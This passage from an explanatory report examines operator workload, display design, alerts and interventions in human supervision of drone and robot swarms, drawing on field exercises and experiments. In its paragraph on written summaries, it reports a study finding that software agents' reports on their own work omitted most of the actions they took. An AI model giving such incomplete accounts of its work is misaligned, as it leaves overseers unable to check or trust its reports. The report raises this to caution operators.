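Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time the operator believes it can. If a drone can manage for 60 seconds but a nervous operator checks it after 30, the basic formula gives four drones instead of seven. An operator who leaves it for 90 seconds may appear to handle ten, but each drone works badly for a third of that time. Perkins and colleagues tested their model in a study and found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one person could handle.

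Few experiments have looked for the point at which adding robots stops helping. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed 35 papers on one person controlling several robots. Two put the limit at nine robots, and another found that performance levelled off at about six. The review excluded swarms with a common goal, so these limits apply to robots that receive their tasks separately.

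### Robots that take orders as a group

One order can move a whole group, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to groups than to single drones. With thirty drones in each group, the figures above and no waiting, one operator could direct seven groups, or 210 drones. That number falls if drones need individual help. If each drone needs thirty seconds of help once an hour, 210 drones create 105 minutes of work every hour, before the operator gives any group orders.

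The formula also relies on averages, which work best when robots run into trouble independently. In a swarm, a drone with a low battery may pass its task to another without involving the operator, but a failed base station or a strong gust can affect fifty drones at once. Two swarms may have the same average neglect time even though one sends its operator requests at a steady rate and the other sends none for twenty minutes and then fifty together.

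Robots that depend closely on one another can be even harder to control by hand. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) cites the example of two vehicles pushing the corners of a box. The operator has to switch repeatedly between them to keep the box straight, so the effort can grow faster than the number of robots.

Supervising more robots can be harder even when a single command controls them all. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, asked 18 people to keep small wheeled robots inside a taped arena. Between one and fifteen robots moved, and a single button made all of them spin and change direction. Participants generally found the task harder, and felt more emotionally aroused, when more robots were moving. Some of the difficulty probably came from having more robots near the edge.

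### Workload in the CCAST field exercise

The best field evidence on one person supervising a large swarm comes from a November 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell, an American army base. Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two operators who took turns commanding the CCAST swarm through a virtual-reality headset. Twelve of the twenty shifts produced workload data. Four of those twelve were held in a hotel conference room because of rain and used only virtual robots. The other eight took place in a mock town, mostly with both real and virtual robots.

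Each operator wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that measured how fast, loudly and often they spoke. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate how much thinking, listening, speaking and physical effort the work required. It added a value for visual workload and put the total on a scale from 0 to 100. Adams and colleagues counted 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as too little work.

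Of the software's 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1 percent, or about half an hour in seventeen hours) were in the overload range, and none showed too little work. The paper gives 3.2 percent, apparently because it divides by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. The operators also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. Their ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the software's estimates, so the two measures did not agree closely.

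The number of robots is a poor guide to when overload occurred, as these six shifts show:

| Shift | Robots available | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, hotel room | 26 virtual | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 13 November | 74 real, 20 virtual | 25 of 1,123 | 2.2% |
| 16 November, visitor day | 91 real, with 30 virtual added later | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00, network failures | Up to 118 real, up to 125 virtual | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
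| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | 25 of 1,094 | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30, two operators | 140 real, 50 virtual | 0 of 1,046, one operator measured | 0% |

An operator with a few robots and a broken radio network may have more to do than one with a hundred working robots. The largest share of overload came in a hotel room with only 26 virtual robots, though that figure may be unreliable because the speech sensor was missing that day and the researchers had to fill in a typical value. The shift on 17 November provides clearer evidence. The longest unbroken overload of the exercise, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came while the operator was trying to give orders to 30 virtual robots through a failing system.

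Both operators also disliked having to choose robots individually. One recalled being "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to assign robots. At one point this operator had to pick virtual drones from a group that also included real ones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew.

### The visitor-day peak

On 16 November, DARPA brought guests to watch, and the team planned to launch all 91 real robots at once and keep as many as possible moving for the first half hour. In the 35 minutes before most of the guests left, 70 of 432 workload estimates (16 percent) were in the overload range, compared with under 5 percent over the rest of the shift.

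The plan made congestion likely because inspecting one building took five drones, and a mission often began with many such inspections at once (Brown and Adams, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the drones had to be widely spaced in a small launch area. A drone whose path was blocked had to hover while it looked for another path. Hovering drained its battery, which lasted only ten to twenty minutes, and the drone then flew home early and added to the traffic over the launch area.

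The operator normally gave the robots time to clear blockages themselves, but with guests watching, the operator stepped in sooner to get the swarm moving across the town. The highest estimate, 70.2, came seven minutes into the shift, when the operator was trying to find out which drones were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled by the simulated enemy. At about 10:20, the operator issued fourteen tactics in about a minute.

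The longest overload of that shift came after the guests had left, when the operator spent more than three and a half minutes trying to find out how many robots were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. Much of the work at the peaks was therefore finding out what had happened to the swarm. Estimates based on the time it takes to give an order can easily leave this out.

### What the exercise leaves uncertain

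Adams and colleagues ask in their title whether one person can supervise a swarm of 100 mixed robots, and they answer with an unqualified yes. Their evidence supports a narrower answer. On visitor day, the operator used 103 different robots, but that count covers the whole shift and includes virtual robots, so it does not mean that 103 real robots were moving at once.

Both operators were developers of the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people placed the robots, changed batteries, watched for safety problems, ran the central dispatcher and revived robots that the simulated enemy had disabled. A team leader often decided which tactic to use next, and the operator entered it.

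The workload figures have technical weaknesses too. Watching the display was probably a major part of the job, but the headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single large aircraft. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values from a plausible range. Stress can raise the heart rate of someone who is standing still, and this seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. Overall, the workload estimates could be too high or too low, and a threshold of exactly 60 makes the count of overloads look more precise than it is.

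Neither a low workload estimate nor a completed mission shows that the operator had good control. Adams and colleagues did not score whether each order was right or how many problems the operator missed. During another network fault on 17 November, one type of drone began to fall out of the sky in high winds soon after launch. The operator's display had stopped updating, and the operator could not start ordering those drones home until about six minutes after the launch. In a different incident, the team kept giving orders while positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, which one operator described as "flying blind".

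Recognising targets was also easier than it would be in a rescue, because the robots only had to read printed tags. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition could add to the operator's workload. For example, a drone might mistake a rolled-up carpet for a body, and the operator would have to deal with the false alarm.

### The RISE test with 174 vehicles

A second team at the same exercise reported a larger swarm. Taranta and colleagues describe Northrop Grumman's system, RISE, in which one operator drew orders on a map with a mouse. The team used more of its vehicles with each shift, and by the end of the two-week event, one operator was controlling 174 physical vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

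One of the opening plans shows why so few commands were enough. The operator drew areas for the aircraft to scan and routes for the ground robots to follow, then set timers so the groups would leave a minute apart. With nine tactics and fourteen drawn shapes or markers, the operator assigned every available vehicle. The staggered start also spread out the traffic that gave the CCAST operator so much trouble on visitor day.

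The operator worked with a commander, who set the objectives and changed the plan, and an engineer, who monitored the network and the condition of the robots. A field officer managed launches and recovery with eight or nine support staff, and the radio supplier sent another engineer. In total, thirteen or fourteen people ran 174 vehicles, or about thirteen vehicles per person. Taranta and colleagues expect better hardware to reduce the need for field staff, but a fire service buying such a system today should budget for more than the operator's salary.

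The vehicles mostly did reconnaissance. The ground robots could not position themselves accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team largely skipped the later, harder phases of the mission. The operator and the rest of the core team were experts on the system, and the paper reports no user study. The test is good evidence that one person can launch and direct more than 150 vehicles in a broad search, but it provides little evidence of how well that person could judge what the vehicles found.

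A swarm that is easy to command can still find things much faster than its operator can check them. In another run, 100 robots detected about 600 tags in the first twenty minutes, or one every two seconds. If each tag had been a possible casualty that took twenty seconds to check, checking them all would have taken 200 minutes, and keeping up with the robots would have taken ten people.

### When the number changes during a mission

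Swarms rarely stay the same size, because drones run out of power and reinforcements arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect people watching a swarm. Its 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

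Sixteen participants saw the swarm grow by two drones, shrink by two or stay the same between clips. Compared with when they saw the same number of drones twice in a row, they generally rated their workload the same or lower after an increase, and the same or higher after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people adjust to a growing swarm gradually, while some of the strain of a larger swarm remains after it shrinks. Changes of two drones had little effect on accuracy.

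The other eighteen participants saw changes of 4 to 16 drones, as well as repeats. With changes of eight, the differences in workload largely disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful or said they had panicked. An operator who receives eight extra drones at once may therefore need a little time before taking on anything difficult.

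The evidence is modest, because participants only watched short clips and a real system could report a missing drone automatically. Hunt and colleagues also suggest using large changes to "shock" operators out of lingering workload. That seems unwise, since large increases came with more mistakes. Adding drones in small groups seems safer.

### Sharing a swarm between two operators

A second operator does not necessarily double what a team can do. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) reports an experiment in which 48 people searched for simulated mines, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. In the harder version, with fourteen robots, a person working alone found an average of 28 mines in twenty minutes, and a pair found about 30 between them. The easiest mines to find were near the doors of buildings, and after those were found, extra effort turned up few more.

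However, people in pairs had more attention to spare. Each answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and felt 27 percent less time pressure. In a rescue, answering more questions could matter more than searching slightly faster, because the questions might concern a trapped family. Pairs also found more mines when one person concentrated on the minesweeping robots, but specialising did not change how many bombs they found.

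Whetten and colleagues then studied spare capacity in a computer simulation. A single simulated operator did best with half of their capacity free, because they could help robots before their performance dropped to the minimum. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20 percent to account for communication. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but more generally, an operator supervising as many robots as the fan-out formula allows can only help robots that are already performing badly.

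Teams also have to decide whether operators may exchange robots. In *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators*, Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2023) had 26 pairs of people work with 20 simulated robots in a small arena. Each operator drove a leader, and the robots followed either leader or formed a radio chain between the two groups. Tasks needed between one and twelve robots. Every pair did one ten-minute trial in which they could send robots to each other and another in which they had to bring both groups together for the larger tasks.

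Sharing robots did not significantly change the score, though the average was slightly lower. It let the two groups work farther apart and reduced the distance travelled by about 7 percent. Operators sometimes wasted time waiting for robots to arrive, and the best operators chose tasks that nearly matched the group they already had. Workload was a little higher with sharing, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Most participants still found the option useful.

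Talking had a clearer benefit. The pairs who could speak to each other, half of the total or slightly more, scored 103 points on average, compared with 96 for those who could only send requests through the interface. Miyauchi and colleagues also note that responsibility may become diffuse when all operators can command all robots. If a drone is stuck on a roof, each operator may assume that another is dealing with it. It is better for each robot to have one named operator at any moment, and for a transfer to count only when the receiving operator accepts it.

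In the last CCAST shift, the two operators divided supervision by splitting their part of the town into west and east. They could talk across the room. The operator who wore sensors was never estimated to be overloaded and felt that the arrangement had lowered their workload. The other operator, who also ran the mission plan, felt that it had raised theirs, because they had to explain possible conflicts and work out whose orders had caused events near the boundary. Neither operator could see the other's orders before they were issued, so a shared display of pending orders might have helped.

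### Setting a limit from peak demand

A rescue team can set its own limit by rehearsing the mission and recording every demand on the operator. The rehearsal should involve ordinary operators, not the system's developers, and include a radio failure, a batch of low batteries and a cluster of possible casualties. The team should record the time operators spend diagnosing problems as well as giving orders. It should then examine their workload over short periods, because an hourly average can hide a dangerous delay when a casualty alert needs an answer within two minutes.

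The number of drones that one operator can supervise at the peak is roughly

$$N = \frac{60(1-s) - g}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the individual attention, in seconds per minute, each drone needs during the busiest period. The symbol $g$ is the time the operator spends each minute on group orders, radio calls and other work that does not depend on the number of drones, and $s$ is the share of time kept free for surprises.

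In a hypothetical flood search, each drone needs an average of 20 seconds of attention every 20 minutes, or one second per minute, which suggests a limit of 60 drones per operator. But when the search reaches a row of terraced houses and the first batteries run low, each drone needs three seconds per minute. The team also wants to keep 30 percent of the operator's time free, which leaves 42 seconds per minute. Group orders and radio calls take 12 of those seconds, and the remaining 30 are enough for ten drones.

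With thirty drones, the same peak would create 102 seconds of work every minute. The backlog would grow by 42 seconds each minute, and after ten minutes the operator would be seven minutes behind. A team can accept some backlog if the waiting tasks are routine, such as approving a new search pattern, but not if they include possible casualties.

If the drones handled battery changes themselves and a better detector removed most false alarms, peak demand might fall to 0.3 seconds per drone per minute, which would raise the limit to 100 drones. The team should set separate limits for different conditions, since a limit that works in clear weather may be far too high when the radio network is failing. If position data arrive late, a sensible first step is to stop launching more drones.

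The number of drones per operator also has to allow for shift handovers. The outgoing operator has to tell the incoming one where the drones are, which alerts are open and what the commander has ruled out, all while still supervising. If this takes 20 seconds of every minute, the same calculation leaves time for only three drones at peak demand. The team should therefore hand over during a lull, keep both operators on duty for several minutes, and transfer the drones in small groups. A third person can watch for new alerts while the two talk.

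Operators need breaks before they are exhausted. On the CCAST visitor day, the operator's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in two hours. The same operator reported considerable physical tiredness near the end of shifts longer than three hours. If operators work for an hour and then rest for half an hour, for example, a team needs three people to keep two workstations staffed, plus cover for illness and extra time for handovers. The right interval depends on the work and on how long the emergency lasts.

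With a second operator, the team should recalculate the limit for each person, adding to $g$ the time the operators spend talking to each other. If they talk for six seconds a minute, each can supervise eight drones at the peak instead of ten, so the pair can supervise sixteen. They can divide the town by area, or one can check possible casualties while the other manages the drones. The second arrangement protects the checks from interruptions, but it works only if neither job overloads the person doing it.

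The team must also plan for one operator dropping out. If one operator's headset fails at the busiest moment, the other has sixteen drones to supervise, twice as many as the calculation allows. Before launch, the team should decide which eight drones will continue the search and which will hold position or return to base until someone can supervise them again.

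## Showing the operator what the swarm is doing

An operator who takes over a colleague's drones in the middle of a search has to rely almost entirely on the screen to learn the swarm's goal, how far it has got, what information it lacks, what it will do next and where it needs human help. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 papers on people working with drone swarms and found very little guidance for designers.

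Operators need more than the robots' positions. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists the information an operator needs when robots have to reach a target in limited time. It includes the robots' positions and the time left, as well as facts derived from the positions, such as how many robots are near the target and where most of the others are. If the software doesn't work these out, the operator has to do it by eye.

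### Dots, outlines and heat maps

| Display | What it shows well | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| A symbol for each robot | Stragglers and robots that move oddly | The overall pattern, once symbols crowd together |
| An outline around the group | Where the group is and which way it is heading | Gaps inside the outline |
| A heat map of where robots are | Movement and coverage of a large swarm | Which robot is which, and whether it is working |
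| One robot's own data | Battery, camera picture and faults | The rest of the swarm while the view is open |

An outline can mislead when one robot strays. If thirty drones are searching a square 200 metres across and the wind carries one 600 metres to the east, an outline drawn tightly around all thirty grows from four hectares to ten. The drones have not searched most of the extra six hectares. A heat map can also mislead, because its brightest spot may be a cluster of blocked drones hovering over the launch area.

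*Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming* (Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 100 people watched two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones, shown first as black dots and then as a heat map. Participants rated the heat map as easier to use (36.8 against 31.9) and more acceptable (34.6 against 29.7). Seventy-nine preferred the heat map for larger swarms and 72 preferred it when time was critical, but 74 preferred individual drones for detecting errors.

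Participants gave their opinions of videos. They did not control the swarm and had no faults to find, and they all saw the dots first, which may have affected their ratings. The study did not measure trust. Hunt and colleagues also write that operators need access to individual robots to diagnose faults, but they cite this study, so their claim is not independent evidence.

A fault usually affects a single battery, motor or lens, so averages across the swarm hide it. If one camera in fifty fails, the share of working cameras falls only from 100 to 98 percent, but that drone's strip of ground is no longer being searched. To send another drone there, the operator has to know which camera failed and when.

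*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays for an operator helping four simulated groups of 200 drones choose the best sites to move to. One display showed every drone, and the other showed each group as a single symbol. The symbols led to better results and reduced the differences between operators of varying ability. They suited the task because the operator needed to know which sites a group favoured, not where each drone was. In earlier studies that the paper reviews, operators who had to guide a swarm to a goal and avoid other places did worse with abstract displays than with ones showing individual robots.

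A sensible default is therefore a group view that highlights the exceptions and lets the operator open any robot's data. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes a tablet display that turned disabled robots light blue and trapped ones yellow. Thirty-one people used it to guide 20 simulated robots past hazards that the robots could not detect. They kept more than half of the robots working in 94 percent of tasks, but the study did not test another display for comparison, so the colours may have contributed little to this result. The display did not let operators select single robots, because robots close together are hard to tap. A list of robots beside the map would avoid this problem.

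### What "92% searched" can hide

A coverage percentage doesn't show the operator which areas the swarm has missed or why. In a hypothetical flood search, the drones' cameras have passed over 46 of 50 hectares. The operator sees "92% searched" on the screen and starts planning the next district. Three of the unsearched hectares are a flooded sports ground, but the fourth contains a care home with 40 residents, where smoke from a burning generator made the drones turn back.

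The percentage counts a square metre of football pitch the same as a square metre of bedroom. If 200 people were in the area and the other 160 were all in the 46 hectares, the drones have looked at the places where 80 percent of the people were. The water has also risen, and the pictures of ten of those hectares are more than an hour old. If only recent pictures count, the drones have covered 36 hectares, or 72 percent. All three figures are correct, but the operator can't tell from any of them that the care home hasn't been searched.

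Longo points out that software has already filtered, combined and scored whatever an operator sees, so choices about the display affect whom the operator notices. A better screen for this search would start from buildings where people may be:

| What the operator needs to know | What the redesigned screen shows |
|---|---|
| The aim | "Find people in occupied buildings", with the time of the commander's last order |
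| Progress | A list of occupied buildings with no usable picture, headed by the care home and its 40 residents |
| What is unknown | The care home dark on the map, marked "smoke, three attempts failed", and older pictures faded |
| What comes next | "Two drones will try again at 14:20" |
| Where a person is needed | A choice between approving a lower pass and asking the commander to send a boat |

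In *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues describe a workshop with 11 professionals who design or operate uncrewed vehicles. The participants' plan for a search after a hurricane included a "fog-of-war", the dark shading that strategy games use for unexplored ground, to show the operator which areas the swarm hasn't searched. The map also needs different marks for houses that a drone has seen only from above and houses whose rooms it has seen through the windows. Otherwise, a house marked as searched may still have someone in the attic.

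### Old data, lost drones and conflicting sensors

A picture of a street loses value as the water rises. Divband Soorati and colleagues built a prototype with one map of what the drones believed was there and another of how confident they were. Confidence rose when a drone visited a place and then slowly faded. One simple way to calculate such fading is

$$c(t) = c_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

where $c_0$ is the confidence just after a visit, $t$ the time since then, and $h$ the time in which confidence halves. With $h$ set to 30 minutes, full confidence falls to a quarter after an hour. A team could choose a few minutes for people on the move and several hours for a collapsed wall.

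Operators of the prototype gave orders by editing the confidence map, lowering the confidence of a place to attract drones and raising it to keep them away. Keeping drones clear of the care home while a helicopter landed would therefore have made the building look thoroughly searched. In the simulations, this false confidence lasted for the rest of the run. The display needs one layer for orders and another for search confidence.

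In a second study, 15 people with computing degrees used the prototype to follow a moving disaster with 15 simulated drones. Their maps were about equally accurate whether they clicked on a place or assigned individual drones to it, and more accurate than those of a swarm left alone. Divband Soorati and colleagues say that choosing individual drones was much more work, but give no workload measurements.

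Positions go out of date faster than pictures. A drone that was flying at 10 metres a second when it sent its last message 30 seconds ago could now be anywhere within 300 metres of its last reported position. A growing circle shows this uncertainty better than a sharp dot. Forecasts can also help, although they will be wrong for a drone that has just crashed. In one experiment that Roundtree and colleagues describe, operators with delayed data did as well as operators without a delay when the screen predicted each robot's position 20 seconds ahead.

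When a drone loses contact, its symbol should stay on the map at its last known position, labelled with the time it was there. Clark and colleagues propose that these drones fall back on behaviour the operator set beforehand, such as patrolling the area of their last instruction. The screen can show the expected path as a dashed line, so that the operator does not mistake it for a path the drone has reported.

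One reason not to show the operator a single score is that it can hide a conflict between sensors. If a heat camera gives a 0.9 chance that a shape is a person and a colour camera gives 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given 0.5. But the conflict may mean that someone is lying under a blanket. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, which deals with screens for detecting hostile drones, recommends showing a compact set of evidence for each detection and letting the operator open the sensor's view in one action. Clark and colleagues also raise the idea of showing how many robots agree. Five drones with the same detector can all make the same mistake, so agreement between different kinds of sensor should count for more.

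A model's confidence score also needs explaining. A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of being right only if about eight in ten detections with that score were right in similar conditions. Telling an operator that "in smoke, five of ten such detections were people" is more useful than showing "0.8".

### When more information helps

In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) gave 120 online participants a simulated swarm and asked them to decide whether blurry images showed casualties. One group could also request a sharper image, which took time because a drone had to fly out and fetch it. Everyone completed two eight-minute searches, one with 8 images and one with 12.

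| | Blurry images only | Sharper images on request |
|---|---|---|
| Images judged | 720 | 656 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 87% |
| Casualties dismissed by mistake | 83 | 49 |
| Average trust rating | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Average workload rating | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Sharper images improved participants' judgement but slowed them down. The count of dismissed casualties leaves out those in images that participants never reached. The group with sharper images correctly identified 58 to 63 percent of all the casualties present, depending on the search, and the other group identified 60 to 66 percent. The difference was not significant. The number of images in a search had no significant effect on trust or workload.

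Abioye and colleagues conclude that the groups performed about equally overall, but their score gives speed twice the weight of accuracy. A team with only one boat might reverse those weights, since each false alarm could keep the boat from someone who needs it. Sharper images did not always prevent errors. In the group that could request them, 31 of the 49 mistaken dismissals came after a request, though people probably made requests for the hardest images.

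Explaining a swarm's behaviour brings a similar trade-off. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, surveyed 26 swarm experts on what such explanations should cover, because it was unclear whether methods from other kinds of AI would suit swarms. One difference is that many robots' actions may need explaining at once. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) found that this could overload operators. Grouping related information helped, as did pairing each event with the action it caused ("wind rising: six drones descended"). In some situations, animation worked better than text.

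More recent experiments also support showing operators less information. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people shared control of an assistive robot. They corrected the robot less when they could see or hear which goal it had inferred from their movements. Adding the probabilities of all possible goals brought no consistent benefit.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on several simulated cockpit tasks at once. A display of what the automation was doing and why raised their workload. They were better at understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen next with a plainer display. The researchers recommend showing the automation's reasons on demand or in selected phases. The study did not involve a swarm, but a hundred drones would give an operator far more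 to read.

Explanations can also reassure people when they should be suspicious. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones. The AI's verdict was wrong on six alerts. Participants had the verdict alone, the verdict and a dashboard of explanations, or the verdict and a chat assistant.

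| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted all the AI's verdicts would have been right 70 percent of the time. The explanations therefore did little more than bring people up to the AI's accuracy, and they made its errors harder to catch. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent answers discouraged people from checking the evidence, and suggest adding a step that makes them stop and verify. An operator assessing a possible casualty could look at the image and give an opinion before seeing the detector's score.

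Operators should be equally suspicious of written summaries. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that software agents' reports on their own work mentioned only about 9 percent of the actions they had carried out, and tended to focus on outcomes. A summary such as "north bank complete" could easily omit three failed attempts to reach a care home. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a system that takes orders in plain language, returns the camera frames behind each find so that the operator can check it. The system has been tested in 255 simulated missions but not with human operators, and frames attached to finds cannot show the operator a person whom the drones missed.

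On this evidence, the main screen should show the goal, the gaps and the exceptions, with detailed reasons one click away. Where a mistake could kill someone, the main screen should also show the raw evidence, even though this slows the operator down.

### Alerts

Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, tested a simulated multi-drone search with ten Swedish search-and-rescue professionals. When the researchers paused the mission and asked what was happening, participants answered 54 percent of the questions correctly. This is a rough measure, because some questions concerned details such as the colour of the latest message. The participants' complaints were more informative. They said that messages came too often and that some disappeared before they could read them. One participant asked for a scrolling list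 in which warnings would stay until dismissed. Another wanted low-battery warnings to offer a choice between sending the drone home and landing it at once.

The counter-drone study recommends combining severity with confidence when ranking alerts. For example, if the two are multiplied, a possible person in the water with a severity of 10 and a confidence of 0.3 scores 3. This ranks above a minor battery warning with a severity of 2 and a confidence of 1, which scores 2. Ranking by confidence alone would put the battery warning first. The formula also needs to include how soon the operator must act, because a minor warning becomes urgent if the drone is about to fall on a crowd.

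Grouping alerts that have the same cause saves the operator time. When a base station fails, fifty drones may each report a lost link, and reading fifty messages at five seconds each takes over four minutes. One message can replace all fifty if it separately lists any drone with a second problem, such as two minutes of battery left, so that the operator doesn't overlook the drone that most needs help.

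Operators who get too many alerts run out of attention and learn to dismiss them without looking. After each rehearsal, the team can review the log, turn off the alerts that nobody needed to act on, and look for problems that raised no alert. An important alert that nobody answers should sound again and then go to a second person.

Even a well-ranked list could omit the care home. If three drones each turned back from the smoke once, each behaved correctly and had no fault to report. The software has to count failed attempts by place as well as by drone to reveal the problem at the building.

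## Intervening in a running swarm and stopping it

Once the operator finds out that smoke has kept three drones away from the care home, they have to correct the search there without disturbing it elsewhere. An intervention is an input that changes what a running swarm is doing. It has six steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong, such as a building that no drone has managed to search.
2. Diagnose the cause, because smoke, a faulty camera and a blocked flight path need different corrections.
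3. Choose the smallest correction that will be enough.
4. Send it to the right robots.
5. Confirm that they received it.
6. Check that the group responded as intended, and go back to the diagnosis if it did not.

In July 2023, a drone show over Melbourne's Docklands went wrong at several of these steps. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the accident almost second by second in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). The drones followed preplanned paths, so they were not strictly a swarm, but the pilot faced much the same task as a swarm operator.

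Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, the pilot's screen listed 45 of the 500 as out of position. The wind was already too strong for them. The wind speed was displayed in a corner of the screen, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew it was there, and the software gave no warning, so the drones flew on towards the harbour. The pilot then ordered them to hold position but had not selected any drones, so nothing happened. A second order five seconds later reached every drone that was still connected, but by then the wind had risen to more than twice their limit and they could not stay up even at full power. Most sank into the water while the screen still showed them in "loiter" mode, which meant they had been ordered to hold position. The company lost 427 drones.

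The screen listed drones as out of position, but a drone's mode showed only its intended action. An operator checking the response has to read the two together, and a sinking drone would be easier to spot if the screen showed measured height and drift next to the mode. By the time the pilot intervened, there may have been no good option left, because recalling all the drones at once would probably have made them collide. It would have been better to intervene half a minute earlier, while they were still above the launch site. The company has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue.

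### From a new fact to a full shutdown

The options below run roughly from the one that gives up least of the mission to the one that gives up most.

| Intervention | Example in a flood search | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add information | Mark the smoke on the map | Very little, if the information is right |
| Redirect a group | Send five drones to approach the care home from upwind | The streets they were searching have to wait |
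| Hold position | Stop the drones on one street while a helicopter passes | Search time and battery |
| Recall | Bring a group back before a storm | The search of that district |
| Land | Put drones down in a car park as the wind rises | A crew has to collect them |
| Shut down | Cut the motors of a drone flying towards a helipad | The drone, and possibly the safety of anyone below |

The number of robots affected matters as much as the type of intervention. Holding three drones for a minute is a smaller correction than redirecting the whole swarm. An operator should usually start near the top of the table, unless there is too little time, such as when a helicopter is ten seconds away.

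Adding information leaves the planning to the robots. In Chen and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, the operator was busiest when choosing between workable alternatives and pointing the robots towards places likely to hold something they needed, such as water. Yadav and colleagues suggest letting people adjust a command, for instance by widening the circle a helper robot flies around a flock, before they take over the steering. Even small corrections like these can backfire. If the drones treat the smoke on the map as a reason to avoid the area, the care home will go unsearched unless the operator also keeps it on the list of unsearched buildings.

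### Giving the swarm time to settle

After an order, a swarm can look disorderly for a while because each robot is still reacting to its neighbours. A second order before the swarm settles may make things worse. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving the swarm alone until it has settled. This differs from neglect time, which limits how long an operator can look away.

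Suppose a group of drones 200 metres wide has to pass between two tower blocks 60 metres apart, ten seconds' flight away. The operator orders the drones to close up, which halves the group's width every ten seconds. If the operator immediately orders them to fly through as well, the group is still 100 metres wide when it reaches the towers. The drones at the edges turn back, the group splits, and regrouping and getting all the drones through takes a minute. If the operator waits ten seconds before giving the second order, the group is 50 metres wide when it arrives and passes through together, 20 seconds after the first order.

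Waiting for a time $\tau$ is worthwhile if

$$\tau + S(\tau) < S(0)$$

where $S(\tau)$ is the time the swarm needs to finish after a second order sent $\tau$ seconds after the first. Here $S(0)$ is 60 seconds and $S(10)$ is 10, so waiting saves 40 seconds. Waiting a full minute would be worse than not waiting at all.

Walker and colleagues had people direct a swarm to find targets despite communication delays. The delays impaired their control, but a display that predicted the swarm's movement helped remove this effect. The operators used neglect benevolence (letting the swarm settle before giving it a new order) in two different ways that were equally successful, so there was no single correct way to time orders. Delay also makes impatience more likely. If the picture on the screen is eight seconds old, a swarm that has already begun to turn will seem not to have responded.

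*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defines neglect benevolence. According to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, finding the exact best time to give an order requires a complex calculation of how long the swarm would take to settle after an order at each possible time. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to time orders that changed a swarm's shape and compared their timing with the optimum. Participants learned to approximate the optimum without doing the calculation, and displays showing the quantities on which the robots were converging could improve their performance. For a flock, one such quantity would be the common heading.

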